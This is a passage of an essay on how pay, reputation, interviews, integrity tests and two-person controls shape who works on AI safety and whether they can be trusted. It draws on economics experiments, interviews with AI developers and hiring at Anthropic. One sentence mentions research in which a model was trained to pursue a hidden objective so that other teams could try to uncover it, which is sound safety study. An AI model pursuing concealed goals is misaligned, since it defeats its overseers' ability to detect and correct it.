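Microsoft has gone further in tying pay to preventing harm, though its scheme concerns cybersecurity rather than AI safety in general. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems. A government review board later called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft responded with the Secure Future Initiative, which its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* describes as an effort to continually improve cybersecurity.

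In June 2024 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress that security would determine a third of the individual performance part of each senior executive's bonus. The company also made security part of every employee's performance review. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, asked for a smaller cash bonus that year because of the company's security failures, and the company cut it by about half.

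The next year, Nadella's cash bonus rose from $5.2 million to $9.56 million, according to *Satya Nadella’s wage reaches US$96 million as Microsoft shares rise*. Microsoft scored its financial results at 117% of target and his operational performance, which included his work on security, at 151.67%. Those figures fit a target bonus of $7.5 million, based 70% on financial results and 30% on operational performance. If security made up a third of the operational part, it earned him about $1 million, roughly 1% of his total pay.

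An incentive of that size can't outweigh the rest of the package, most of which was stock. It may still matter, because an executive who knows that the board will ask about security every year is likely to ask her own staff about it. Because the board's committee judges performance as a whole, executives can't just pursue one number, as managers did with injury rates at Texas City. The scheme depends instead on the committee's judgement and on how much it finds out.

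That judgement is difficult because security flaws can go unnoticed until after the year being judged. In July 2025, a few weeks after the financial year ended, hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations. The flaws must already have existed during the year for which the board gave Nadella his high score. The attack is a good reason to defer this kind of bonus for several years, until more of the flaws have come to light. It does not show that the new bonuses failed, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without them.

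### What colleagues and customers reward

Below the level of senior executives, the rewards that AI company employees notice day to day are often informal. According to staff accounts from September 2026, AI companies celebrate the people who build models more than those who urge caution. These accounts are impressions, and employees who speak out may be less content than their colleagues. If the accounts are accurate, though, the companies are rewarding speed without writing it into any contract.

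For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team. All built AI agents, systems that use tools and take actions for a user, and had worked on reducing their products' risks. The researchers asked each developer to rank five risks relevant to their product and explain the order.

The developers mostly gave priority to risks that threatened the product. Fourteen mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would use it, and 12 failures after release. They paid less attention to wider effects, such as lost jobs. One developer put off addressing the risk that an agent might exploit its users' trust because that risk came much later on the product's road map.

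They also described many reasons to leave a risk alone. Twenty-two said that precautions added to engineering costs, 12 that they made the agent perform worse, and nine that there was too little time. Fifteen described risks that seemed to be somebody else's responsibility. In one case, a team depended on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's owners did not consider a priority. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers usually met more obstacles than encouragement unless they could connect a risk to business success.

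We would expect this from the multitask model. Outside incentives can also influence individual developers, since 11 of the 35 gave legal or regulatory consequences as a reason to act. A law that makes a neglected risk expensive for the company can turn it into a product risk, which developers already take seriously.

The model fits less well with the finding that some developers gave a risk higher priority when nobody yet knew how to reduce it. One example was the many ways an agent might leak confidential data. People who wanted only quick, visible results would have started with the easy problems. But leaks also threaten the business, so this is weak evidence that the developers cared about safety for its own sake.

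The interviews recorded developers' stated priorities rather than their actions, and IBM's products may differ from the most powerful models. Everyone in the study had already worked on reducing risks, so they may be more interested in risks than the typical developer. Three of the researchers who analysed the interviews also worked for IBM, although they discussed their interpretation with colleagues outside the company.

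### Which safety research companies publish

The same pull towards useful work may affect safety researchers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39% of the papers, dealt with better ways to train models using human feedback. That work began as safety research, but it also makes models more helpful to customers. None of the 80 papers was specifically about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, and only one involved creating a deliberately flawed model to study deception or similar behavior.

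Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for companies to do safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation and more useful products. They expected these incentives to remain weak for some subjects, including research on deliberately flawed models. Published papers are an imperfect measure of a company's safety work, because companies may keep valuable work secret and counting papers gives trivial and important results equal weight.

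The overlap between safety and usefulness would also make it hard to reward a company for the resources it puts into safety. Anthropic reported that, in a sample week in July 2026, safety work used 6% of its computing power for AI research and development, and 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. If a regulator or a bonus plan set a target of 20%, the company could reach it by moving computing power to neglected safety problems, or by reclassifying as safety the work on human feedback that it would have done anyway.

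Delaney and colleagues left the values of employees and leaders out of their analysis, partly because they expected companies to become more driven by profit. Their forecast for research on deliberately flawed models now looks too pessimistic. In 2025, for example, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and tested whether other teams could discover it. Researchers who cared about the problem may have pushed for this work despite weak incentives. The work could also have improved Anthropic's reputation for safety, which would have helped the company recruit more such researchers.

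## How pay and reputation change who applies

A reputation for safety can help an AI company recruit people who care about it. But the same company may also attract people for other reasons, by offering a base salary of $400,000 and shares that could make its staff rich. Economists have made two opposing predictions about how higher pay affects the motives of the people who apply.

There are two competing predictions about how higher pay changes who applies. One is that it attracts people who mainly want money, whom a modest salary would keep out, while people who care about the work would do it for less. The other is that it attracts abler people who care just as much, because a gifted engineer who worries about AI can earn a great deal elsewhere and may have a family to support. On this view, an employer who pays badly gets only the caring people whom nobody else wants.

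A raise can lower the share of applicants who care about safety while increasing their number. Suppose 100 people apply at the old salary, 40 of whom care about safety, and a raise brings in another 100, of whom 20 care. An employer who hires ten people at random now gets, on average, three who care instead of four. An employer who can recognise the applicants who care has 60 to choose from instead of 40. When Ashraf and colleagues advertised better career prospects in Zambia, the selection panels mostly avoided the less caring applicants, but that experiment did not vary the salary.

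### Higher wages for public jobs in Mexico

In the summer of 2011, a Mexican government program set out to hire 350 community development agents, who would look for ways to improve public services and work on them with local authorities. According to J-PAL, a network of economists who run field experiments, the places where the agents would work had almost half the income per person of other municipalities, 50% higher infant mortality and more drug violence.

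In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi used this recruitment drive to test the effect of pay. The program randomly assigned the salary announced at each recruitment site. Applicants took exams that measured their intelligence, personality and motivation, and the program then randomized the job offers.

The higher salary attracted applicants with higher IQs, more suitable personalities and a stronger inclination towards public sector work. Dal Bó and colleagues found no evidence that it attracted less motivated people. Higher pay also made people more likely to accept an offer. They estimated a labor supply elasticity of about 2, so a 10% raise would let the program hire roughly 20% more people. Higher pay also helped overcome applicants' reluctance to take jobs far away or in the worst-off municipalities.

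This is good evidence against the worry that higher pay attracts people who care mainly about money, at least for ordinary salaries in poor areas. However, applicants knew the exams were part of a job application, so they had a reason to exaggerate their public spirit, and a stronger one where the salary was higher. The experiment also measured who applied and accepted, not how well they worked afterwards.

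### Pay as a clue about the job

A year later, an experiment in Uganda had a less encouraging result. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women as community health promoters. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied the earnings that women heard about before deciding whether to apply. The study covered 11,708 women, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*. About 6,800 took part in an experiment on what the earnings led them to believe about the job, and about 4,900 in one on who applied.

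*Financial Incentives as Signals* reports that telling women about higher earnings attracted 36% more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill a vacancy. But women who heard about higher earnings thought the job did less good for the community, and those who cared most about helping were less likely to apply. Deserranno found that the women who cared most about helping stayed longest and performed best.

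A raise can drive an applicant away. Suppose a job pays 3 and people think it brings the community a benefit worth 6. One woman gives that benefit full weight, so she values the job at 9 and prefers it to an alternative worth 8.5. Another gives the benefit only a fifth of the weight, so she values the job at 4.2 and prefers an alternative worth 5. Now the advertised pay rises to 5, and both conclude that such a well-paid job must do less good, say 3. The first woman now values the job at 8 and no longer applies, while the second values it at 5.6 and applies.

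A raise hurts an employer more if it convinces people who care about the work that the job is not for them than if it only attracts people who don't care. A good interviewer can still find the caring applicants in a larger pool, but can't select people who never apply.

The posts in Mexico were salaried government jobs, so applicants may have relied less on the wage to guess what the work was like. A famous AI company is probably closer to that case, since most applicants have firm opinions about it before they see a salary. Applicants are more likely to misjudge a new organisation that tests AI models by what it pays. If it advertises a product engineer's salary, some of the people it most wants may assume it is a consultancy.

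### Whether dishonest students want public jobs

Caring about a community is different from being honest, and an evaluator who signs a safety report needs to be honest. Two groups of economists used dice to test whether dishonest people prefer public service and got opposite results.

Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, studied students in Bangalore. According to IEA's *Dishonest students prefer government careers*, 669 students who were about to graduate each rolled a die 42 times in private and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a student had lied about any one roll, but an honest total should be close to 147. About a third reported totals so high that an honest person would have less than a 1% chance of reaching them.

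The students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job, according to The Crimson's *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service* (2013), which reported on an early version of the study. To check whether the game predicted real misconduct, the researchers also gave it to nurses. Those who claimed more points than the median nurse were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. Hanna and Wang found that the most able applicants were about as prone to corruption as the rest, so selecting for ability would not have helped. Wang told The Crimson that the results do not necessarily apply outside India.

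They did not apply in Denmark, which usually ranks among the world's least corrupt countries. For *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019) ran an online experiment with 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 40 rounds, students thought of a number from 1 to 6, watched a die land on the screen, and then reported the number they had thought of. A correct guess earned 2 kroner, about 33 cents.

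An honest student guesses correctly one time in six. If a student cheats in a fraction *c* of the rounds, the chance of reporting a correct guess is

1/6 + (5/6)*c*.

The researchers could therefore estimate how often a student had cheated from the number of correct guesses the student claimed. The average student claimed 20.7 correct guesses out of 40, while an honest student would have averaged about 6.7. That difference corresponds to cheating in 42% of rounds. Barfort and colleagues estimated that 14% to 17% of students hardly cheated at all and that 17% to 23% cheated practically every time.

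Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time, and the others cheated 46% of the time. Attitudes to money seem to explain part of this gap. Early in the survey, students could keep a gift of 15 kroner or donate some or all of it to charity. Those who gave it all away cheated about 24 percentage points less than those who gave nothing, and were also more likely to want a public career. Students who considered the wage one of the two most important features of a job cheated more and were 20 percentage points less likely to want a public career. Differences in generosity and interest in pay accounted for 30% of the gap in cheating, and differences in school grades accounted for none of it.

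### Why India and Denmark differ

The dice game itself is probably not the reason, since cheating was correlated with much the same traits in both countries. *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector* also reports a very strong negative correlation between cheating and public service motivation among 441 prospective public employees in Denmark.

Relative pay is a better explanation. Danish graduates in these subjects typically start on about 5,000 kroner a month less in the public sector than in the private sector, whereas public employees in many developing countries earn more than private ones. Barfort and colleagues asked the students which sector they would choose at nine pay gaps. When private jobs paid 20,000 kroner a month more, students who still chose the public sector cheated 31% of the time, compared with 43% for those who chose the private sector. At roughly the current pay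 gap, the difference was 9 percentage points. When the public sector paid at least 10,000 kroner more, the students who chose it cheated more than those who chose the private sector.

The offers were imaginary, but the students' answers predicted the real choices of the 155 who had graduated and started work by the end of 2017 well. The honest students were again more likely to be in public service, by about the same margin, although with so few people the result could be due to chance.

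Corruption may also sustain itself, because a public job appeals more to people who want bribes if they expect officials to take them, while a clean service offers them little. The Danish experiment could not test this because it did not vary how corrupt the students thought the public sector was. A study of Indonesian students that Barfort and colleagues cite found no link between bribery in an experimental game and wanting a public job.

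The most dishonest Danish students were particularly likely to want jobs in finance, by far the best-paid option. For graduates who want to work on AI safety, a leading AI company resembles the banks, and a regulator or nonprofit evaluator resembles the Danish public sector. If the pattern carries over, AI companies should expect more applicants who would slant a result for money than a modestly paid evaluator gets.

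In Becker and Stigler's theory, well-paid people have more to lose if their employer catches them cheating. A high salary may attract people who would cheat but also deter them from doing so, at least where someone is likely to check, so cutting pay is not an obvious remedy.

### Work that people consider immoral

A bad reputation can change who applies even if pay stays the same. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) compared wages in industries such as tobacco, weapons and lending with how immoral people in Switzerland considered each industry. An industry rated one standard deviation more immoral paid between 7.4% and 14.8% more, depending on which industries were included and who rated them. The comparison allowed for age, experience and managerial duties, but some of the extra pay may be for other unpleasant features of these jobs.

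Schneider and colleagues created an immoral job in a laboratory to isolate the effect of immorality. First, 240 participants played a game in which they could lie for money, and 27.5% did. The participants then competed for work advising a client, who had to choose one of ten options. Nine options earned the client a franc and paid for a child's malaria treatment. The tenth earned the client nothing and took a treatment away. Some participants had to recommend one of the good options, while others had to recommend the tenth and write that it would save the most children.

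Almost everyone competed for the honest job. People who had lied in the opening game sought the dishonest job in 91% of rounds, compared with 62% for the others. The liars were also 27 percentage points more likely to be employed. Because so many people held back, the dishonest job paid about 2.60 francs more per round than the roughly 2.90 it would otherwise have paid. The premium did not shrink over 15 rounds, even though those who refused could see what the others earned.

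The honest participants may have refused because they wanted fewer children to miss treatment. In a follow-up with 354 people, the harmful job was to spread a false statement about gun violence and move money from a gun safety charity to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. Refusing this job could not reduce the harm, because a computer did the work if a participant turned it down. A participant who took the job could pay 0.20 francs to cut the amount moved from 0.60 francs to 0.40, which the computer never did, so anyone who cared only about reducing the harm should have tried to get hired.

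The more honest participants still asked for the job less often than the others (79% of the time compared with 97%) and were 21.5 percentage points less likely to be employed in it. One person left the experiment and gave up the money, despite knowing that this would not change the donations.

The absence of honest workers from the harmful job mattered a little. Across that job and a similar one that helped the gun safety charity, honest workers paid for the better outcome 40% of the time, and the others 16%. At those rates, an honest worker in the harmful job would move about 8% less money to the gun lobby. But workers in the harmful job were twice as likely to pay for the better outcome as those in the helpful job, 34% against 17%. Schneider and colleagues cautiously suggest that the harmful job's higher wages made this easier to afford. A job with a bad reputation may therefore attract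 less scrupulous people, but they may not behave as badly in it as their record suggests.

A good reputation should have the opposite effect. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hedblom, Hickman and List in which a firm received substantially more applicants when it advertised its work as socially oriented. They also cite evidence that firms with better environmental ratings pay less for the same occupation, as Besley and Ghatak's model would predict. In the gun experiment, however, the helpful job was no cheaper to fill than a neutral one, and honest people were no more interested in it than anyone else. A stigma may therefore drive away conscientious people more effectively than a good mission attracts them.

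### Whether conscientious people should avoid AI companies

Some people who fear AI have tried to create such a stigma. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, publicly asked researchers to stop making AI more capable. A reply called *Devil's Advocate* considers what happens if only conscientious people comply. If few people have the necessary skills, progress slows, and it may stop if too few remain. But if the field has enough people to continue without them, its workforce becomes less conscientious. The writer thought that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta already had enough people. In 2023, Marginal Revolution published a reader's email that makes the same case more briefly, under the title *A brief observation on AGI risk and employee selection (from my email)*.

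A critic of *Devil's Advocate* answered that being thoughtful does not help anyone build a safe system. It may make people unwilling to build a dangerous one, but companies hire them to build AI, and they cannot refuse and keep their jobs. That seems too strong, because in the hypothetical case of the four odd test runs, a thoughtful engineer would do something useful that the job did not require.

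Much of this disagreement is about how easily a company can replace someone. Suppose an engineer is considering a job where the work would do 10 units of harm by bringing dangerous AI closer, whoever is hired. She would prevent 3 units of harm by being careful, while the next candidate would prevent 1. If she accepts, the net harm is 7. If she refuses, the net harm is 9 if the next candidate takes the job and zero if it stays empty.

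If there is a 90% chance that someone else will take the job, refusing leads to 8.1 units of harm on average, so she should accept. If the chance is 50%, refusing leads to 4.5 units on average, so she should refuse. She should be indifferent at about 78%.

People who want a careful researcher to join an AI company must assume that the company could easily replace her skill but not her care, while people who want her to stay away must assume that her skill is scarce or that her care would make little difference. Brookings reported second-hand that perhaps 100 people could build a state-of-the-art model. That figure would support staying away if it were reliable, but a researcher that rare would also have unusual influence inside the company, which is a reason to join. A junior engineer is easier to replace and has less influence, so both arguments are weak in her case.

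The kind of job matters more than people in this dispute usually acknowledge. If a security post would do only 1 unit of harm and let the engineer prevent 3, she should accept it no matter how easily the company could replace her. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, reached a similar view in a 2023 review of working at AI companies. It thought speeding up AI was probably harmful overall, and advised against work that makes training large models more efficient unless the applicant was confident that the company was a force for good. It was much more positive about safety research and information security. It had asked 22 well-informed people about jobs that also advance AI, and the 11 who replied disagreed with one another.

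A commenter on the review objected that safety-minded staff had already helped AI companies look safer than they were. If so, even a security officer does some harm by improving the company's reputation, which makes it easier to hire the people who build the models. Nobody has measured that effect, and it would have to be large to cancel out the benefit of preventing a theft.

The calculation also changes if the engineer can do something useful elsewhere. If she could prevent 2 units of harm by working for a regulator, the average harm after refusing falls from 8.1 to 6.1, and she should stay out even with a 90% chance that someone replaces her. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, written with Bharat Chandar, Frazier (2026) argues for staying in universities because, as professors and students leave for the companies, society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what they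 build. But people outside the companies cannot study the newest models, which Frazier says are months ahead of those available to the public.

The number of people who refuse also matters. A company with many applicants can quickly replace one engineer, but it has fewer replacements left if hundreds refuse. In the malaria experiment, where nobody stepped in for those who refused, workers eventually did about six units of the honest job in each round but fewer than four of the dishonest one. In the gun experiment, where the computer stepped in, refusals changed only wages and who did the work. A campaign against working in AI could have either result, depending on how many skilled people it persuades. If it persuades only the most scrupulous tenth, their departure will probably change the character of the workforce more than its size.

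Conscientious people who leave may also go on building AI. According to former employees quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 largely because they believed its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Their departure removed careful people from OpenAI and created another company racing to build the same technology.

### Anthropic's recruits and its share price

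Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Anthropic was then a small research group whose shares might never have been worth anything. When it went public in November 2026, it had more than 5,000 employees, and its market value at the end of the first day was about $1.76 trillion.

Someone who received $100,000 of Anthropic shares in 2023 would have had about $23 million on paper by August 2026, before accounting for dilution and limits on selling, according to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026). The shares of people who joined in late 2025 had grown fivefold in value. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that the company was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for experienced software engineers. Some applicants were reportedly spending more than $4,000 on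 coaches to help them get hired.

Dario Amodei reportedly worries about recruits who come for the money, and Exame points out that this is a commercial concern too. Anthropic markets itself as the careful AI company, and people who came for the shares may leave for a better offer. The company has since begun asking applicants how they would feel if a safety decision made its shares worthless.

It has also become less clear that a careful person would want to work at Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". More than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it went public. The dispute may put off the applicants whom the company's reputation used to attract, while people indifferent to AI safety have no reason to take notice of it.

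The effect of pay and reputation on who applies matters more when a company grows quickly. If Anthropic had 500 careful employees when it was small and has hired 4,500 people since, the original group is now a tenth of the staff even if none of them has left. The culture then depends mostly on who applied after the shares became valuable. But not all of the newcomers hold safety-relevant roles. Of more than 500 vacancies that Fore counted in August 2026, about 90 were in sales, just over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security.

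None of this measures what the recruits want. A software engineer who moves to Anthropic for $400,000 and very valuable shares may also be deeply worried about AI, and an outsider couldn't tell from the offer. Amodei sees more of his recruits than any journalist does, but his worry is an impression, and the public heard about it second-hand.

Employees' refusals of outside offers are slightly better evidence, because they involve giving something up. But Anthropic's rising shares gave its staff a financial reason to turn down Meta in 2025, and a high retention rate would be just as hard to interpret. Departures from other companies are no clearer as evidence. Exame reports that several of Meta's expensive recruits left soon after arriving, and that researchers often move for access to computing power, influence over what a company builds, or freedom to pursue their own ideas. These motives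 are intrinsic, or close to it, but none is concern for safety. Some researchers also believe AI will soon do much of their work, and want to make their money first.

Anthropic's stock market listing may change who applies next. Its market value fell from $1.76 trillion towards $1 trillion within ten days. New employees can no longer expect gains like those of 2023, because another 230-fold rise from $1 trillion would make the company worth about twice the world's annual output. People who want to get rich quickly now have a better chance at a young start-up. Those who want a high, dependable income have a new reason to choose Anthropic, because they can check its share price daily.

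## Whether an employer can identify trustworthy people

Every candidate for a job at Anthropic must pass a culture interview. One applicant told Mills that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Candidates also describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it. Interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script, so some applicants remember a milder question about giving up revenue for safety.

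Candidates face up to five rounds of interviews and tests, and failing the culture interview almost always ends an application, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg Businessweek. Anthropic has held culture interviews since it began, but two former employees told Mills that it added the question about the shares later. Posts on Blind, an anonymous website for employees, suggest that candidates were already getting that question in 2025.

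### What a rehearsed answer is worth

Applicants can now read the question in advance and guess which answer Anthropic hopes to hear. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly, saying they would not be happy if the shares went to zero and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. The candidate added that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer", so later applicants can learn from the post what to avoid.

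The Decoder reports that applicants who pay for coaching spend $4,600 on average, and that the coaches include current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who work anonymously. Anthropic bans AI tools in live interviews unless it says otherwise, but its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* encourages candidates to prepare with Claude. Anthropic's staff also use Claude to develop interview questions.

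Suppose 40 of every 100 applicants care more about safety than about money, and the company hires only from those who give the answer it wants.

| | Caring applicants who give the wanted answer | Other applicants who give it | Share of those passing who care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody expects the question | 80% | 30% | 64% |
| Everyone has rehearsed | 95% | 90% | 41% |
| Only the others have rehearsed | 80% | 90% | 37% |

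Asking applicants an unexpected question raises the share of caring recruits from 40% to 64%. The question has almost no effect once every applicant has rehearsed for it. If caring applicants are too honest to rehearse and the others are not, the company would do better to choose recruits at random.

*En las entrevistas de Anthropic preguntan qué harías*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, argues that candidates who spend a fortune on coaching reveal whether they come for the mission or the salary. That is too harsh, because someone who badly wants to prevent a disaster also has a reason to prepare. The article is more convincing when it argues that saying yes is easy in an interview and much harder once the shares trade and a rival doubles its offer. An applicant who has no shares yet gives up nothing by claiming not to mind losing them. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival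 companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the price Anthropic sold its shares for in November 2026.

The question about a moral quandary is probably better. A coached candidate can polish or invent a story, but an interviewer can ask what happened next, who else was involved and whether any of them would confirm it.

### Signals that cost something

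The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that an employer can tell two kinds of applicants apart by something they do only if one kind would rather give up the job than do it. Suppose an AI company pays its safety evaluators $100,000 a year less than its product engineers. An engineer who is indifferent to safety will choose the product job, while one who values the safety work at $150,000 a year will take the pay cut.

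Offering lower pay puts off people who are mildly interested in money, but not a thief who expects to sell the model for millions or an ambitious engineer who plans to move to a product team after a year. It also favors people who can afford to earn less. Accepting a pay cut of $100,000 is weak evidence of the motives of someone with $40 million in shares, and the cut may exclude a caring applicant with debts.

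Anthropic does not negotiate pay, so it can't learn much from how candidates bargain. It can learn something from the offers they turn down, if those offers were better. Fore reports that when new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they rejected. Amodei believes this has led rivals to copy Anthropic's policies. But a recruit's explanation is weak evidence of motive, because giving it requires no sacrifice and pleases the new boss.

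What people did before they wanted the job is harder to fake than interview answers. An applicant who worked on AI safety for years when it paid badly, or who once delayed a project to report a fault, has already made sacrifices for safety. The most credible evidence that someone will make such sacrifices is often a quarrel with a previous employer. Jacob Coxon's decision to leave Anthropic before any of his shares there had vested is better evidence of his convictions than any interview could provide, but many employers would hesitate to hire him because it also shows that he might leave them.

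An employer can also watch what candidates do without asking what they believe. It could give them a file of test results that contains four odd runs, ask for a summary and see who mentions the odd runs. The exercise would measure attentiveness as well as care, and both are useful in an evaluator. But it works only while candidates don't know about it, so the company would have to keep changing the oddity, especially if its own staff coach candidates on the side.

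### Integrity tests

Some employers use written integrity tests. Overt tests consist of direct questions about dishonesty, such as how many employees steal from work or whether the applicant ever has. Personality-based tests measure traits such as conscientiousness and self-control, often without revealing that the employer is interested in theft.

Psychologists disagree about how well these tests predict misconduct. In a 1993 meta-analysis of 665 results from earlier studies, Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Frank Schmidt estimated a correlation of 0.47 between test scores and counterproductive behavior such as theft, rule-breaking and absence, on a scale from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction). Chad Van Iddekinge and three colleagues did a similar analysis of 104 studies in 2012 and estimated 0.32. When they counted only misconduct in employers' records, the figure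 fell to 0.15.

Suppose an employer hires only from the better-scoring half of applicants. If scores and conduct both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.47 between them means that about 66% of these applicants will also be in the better half for conduct. The figure is 60% at a correlation of 0.32 and 55% at 0.15, compared with 50% when choosing at random.

The estimates differ partly because the researchers chose different studies. Companies that sell the tests had produced much of the evidence behind the 1993 estimate. Van Iddekinge and colleagues kept only studies that met professional standards, and drew about equally on test publishers and independent researchers. The correlation between integrity scores and job performance was 0.27 in the publishers' studies and 0.12 in the independent ones. Ones and colleagues also made larger statistical corrections, including one to account for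 employers having already turned away many of the worst scorers. In a reply, they defended their approach and objected to how many studies the newer analysis had left out.

How misconduct is measured matters even more. When employees reported their own misdeeds, the 2012 correlation was 0.42. That is probably too high, because a person who admits to petty theft on a test is likely to admit to it in a survey, and a liar will deny it on both. The figure of 0.15 is probably too low, because employers never discover most theft. If the true value is somewhere in between, testing would help a shop that hires a thousand cashiers reduce its total losses. Both analyses concern fairly common misbehavior, so they offer little help in recognising the one engineer who would steal a model.

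### Lie detectors and rare offenders

Serious offenders are so rare that even a much better test would flag mostly harmless people. Suppose 10 of an AI company's 5,000 staff would do serious harm, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 8 dangerous people and 499 harmless ones, so only 1.6% of the people it flags are dangerous. The company can hardly dismiss all 507, and the test has missed two dangerous people.

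The test is still informative. Among the 4,493 people who pass, about one in 2,250 is dangerous, compared with one in 500 before the test. When hiring, a company with plenty of good applicants might be willing to turn away 499 harmless people to exclude eight dangerous ones, though most of the burden would fall on the harmless people.

Testing the 507 again with an equally accurate test would leave about 6 dangerous people and 50 harmless ones, so 11% of the remaining suspects would be dangerous. But that assumes the two tests' errors are unrelated, and a person who fails a lie detector test because of nerves may well be nervous at the next one.

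The US National Research Council made a similar calculation about the polygraph in 2003. A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. The council's committee found that polygraph tests could separate lies from truth about a specific event much better than chance, though far from perfectly, if the people tested had no training in beating them. Security screening is harder because the examiner has no particular event to ask about.

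The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A polygraph sensitive enough to catch eight spies would also implicate about 1,600 innocent people. A stricter threshold would implicate only about 40 innocent people but miss eight of the ten spies. The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It accepted that the polygraph might still be useful, because the prospect of a test could deter some people or lead them to confess. AI companies have little room to try this, because a 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs in hiring.

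### One unreliable person in a thousand

It is enough for any one person to notice the four odd runs. If ten engineers each have a 20% chance of opening the log, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. Hiring people with a 30% chance raises that to 97%. An employer can therefore benefit a lot from modestly better staff, even if a few of them are useless.

Theft is different because it takes only one dishonest person, however honest the average employee is. If each of 1,000 people is reliable with probability 0.999, the chance that all of them are is 0.999^1000, or 37%. To raise this to 90%, the employer could hire at most about one unreliable person in 9,500. No known test is nearly accurate enough to screen people to that standard.

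Limiting access works much better. If only 50 of those 1,000 people can copy the model, the chance that all 50 are reliable is 95%, even if screening doesn't improve. These figures assume that people fail independently. If staff recruit their friends, or a foreign government puts pressure on several of them at once, unreliable people will come in clusters.

A two-person rule reduces the danger further by requiring two people to act together to do anything sensitive. Suppose the company divides its 1,000 staff at random into 500 permanent pairs. The chance that any pair contains two unreliable people is only about 0.05%. But if staff can choose their partners and unreliable people find each other, the company is at risk whenever it employs at least two of them, which has a 26% chance of happening. The company should therefore assign the partners itself.

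The organisation that operates the internet's root key, which helps computers confirm that website addresses are genuine, checks its staff and uses two-person controls. Its operators do most of the work on the key by hand, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) describes strict personnel security as necessary to prevent devastating consequences.

Requiring two people to approve an action is a weaker safeguard when both want the same wrong thing. Two engineers who believe that a reckless rival must not win may both approve a release they should have rejected. Hume described a similar effect in party members, who lost their sense of shame in one another's company. The rule also does little about omissions. A company can forbid anyone to copy a model alone, but the same rule won't make anyone check a log that nobody has thought to open.

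### How the US military checks nuclear weapons staff

The US military combines selection, monitoring and two-person controls for people who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons. Under its Personnel Reliability Program, a certifying official must interview each person and review their background investigation, service record and medical history, including mental health, before they can begin nuclear duties.

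Certification lasts only as long as a member remains fit for the work. Members must report their own problems, such as debts or a new medication, and supervisors and colleagues must report worrying changes in one another. If a doctor prescribes a member a strong painkiller, the official can suspend them from nuclear duties until the treatment ends. For more serious problems, such as drug abuse, the official can remove them from the program. Even fully certified staff work under a two-person rule.

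A commander who sees an officer every day only has to judge whether he is fit for duty now, which is more realistic than expecting an interviewer to predict someone's conduct for decades. But an officer with depression has a reason to hide it, because he knows that admitting it could damage his career. The program does not guarantee ordinary honesty either. Missile officers it had certified later cheated on their proficiency tests.

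Nobody has launched an American nuclear weapon without authority, but this doesn't prove that the screening works. The weapons also have locks and codes, and such a launch might never have happened even without these safeguards.

The rest of the federal government has also moved towards repeated checks. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *The Personnel Vetting Process* that people with a security clearance used to undergo a new investigation every five to ten years. An automated system now regularly searches databases for signs of trouble, including arrests, bad credit, suspicious payments and foreign travel. Such a search could reveal that an engineer was short of money, but not that she had stopped reading her test logs.

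### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who studied anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone in sending them. He killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial. A National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence could not by itself prove where the anthrax came from.

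Whether or not Ivins was guilty, the army had overlooked serious warnings about him. A panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff examined his medical records after his death and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. He had a long record of obsessive and threatening behavior and had described some of it to people who treated him. The panel found that the army could have learned this if anyone had followed up. Ivins had also passed a polygraph early in the investigation, though the Justice Department later claimed he had used tricks to beat it.

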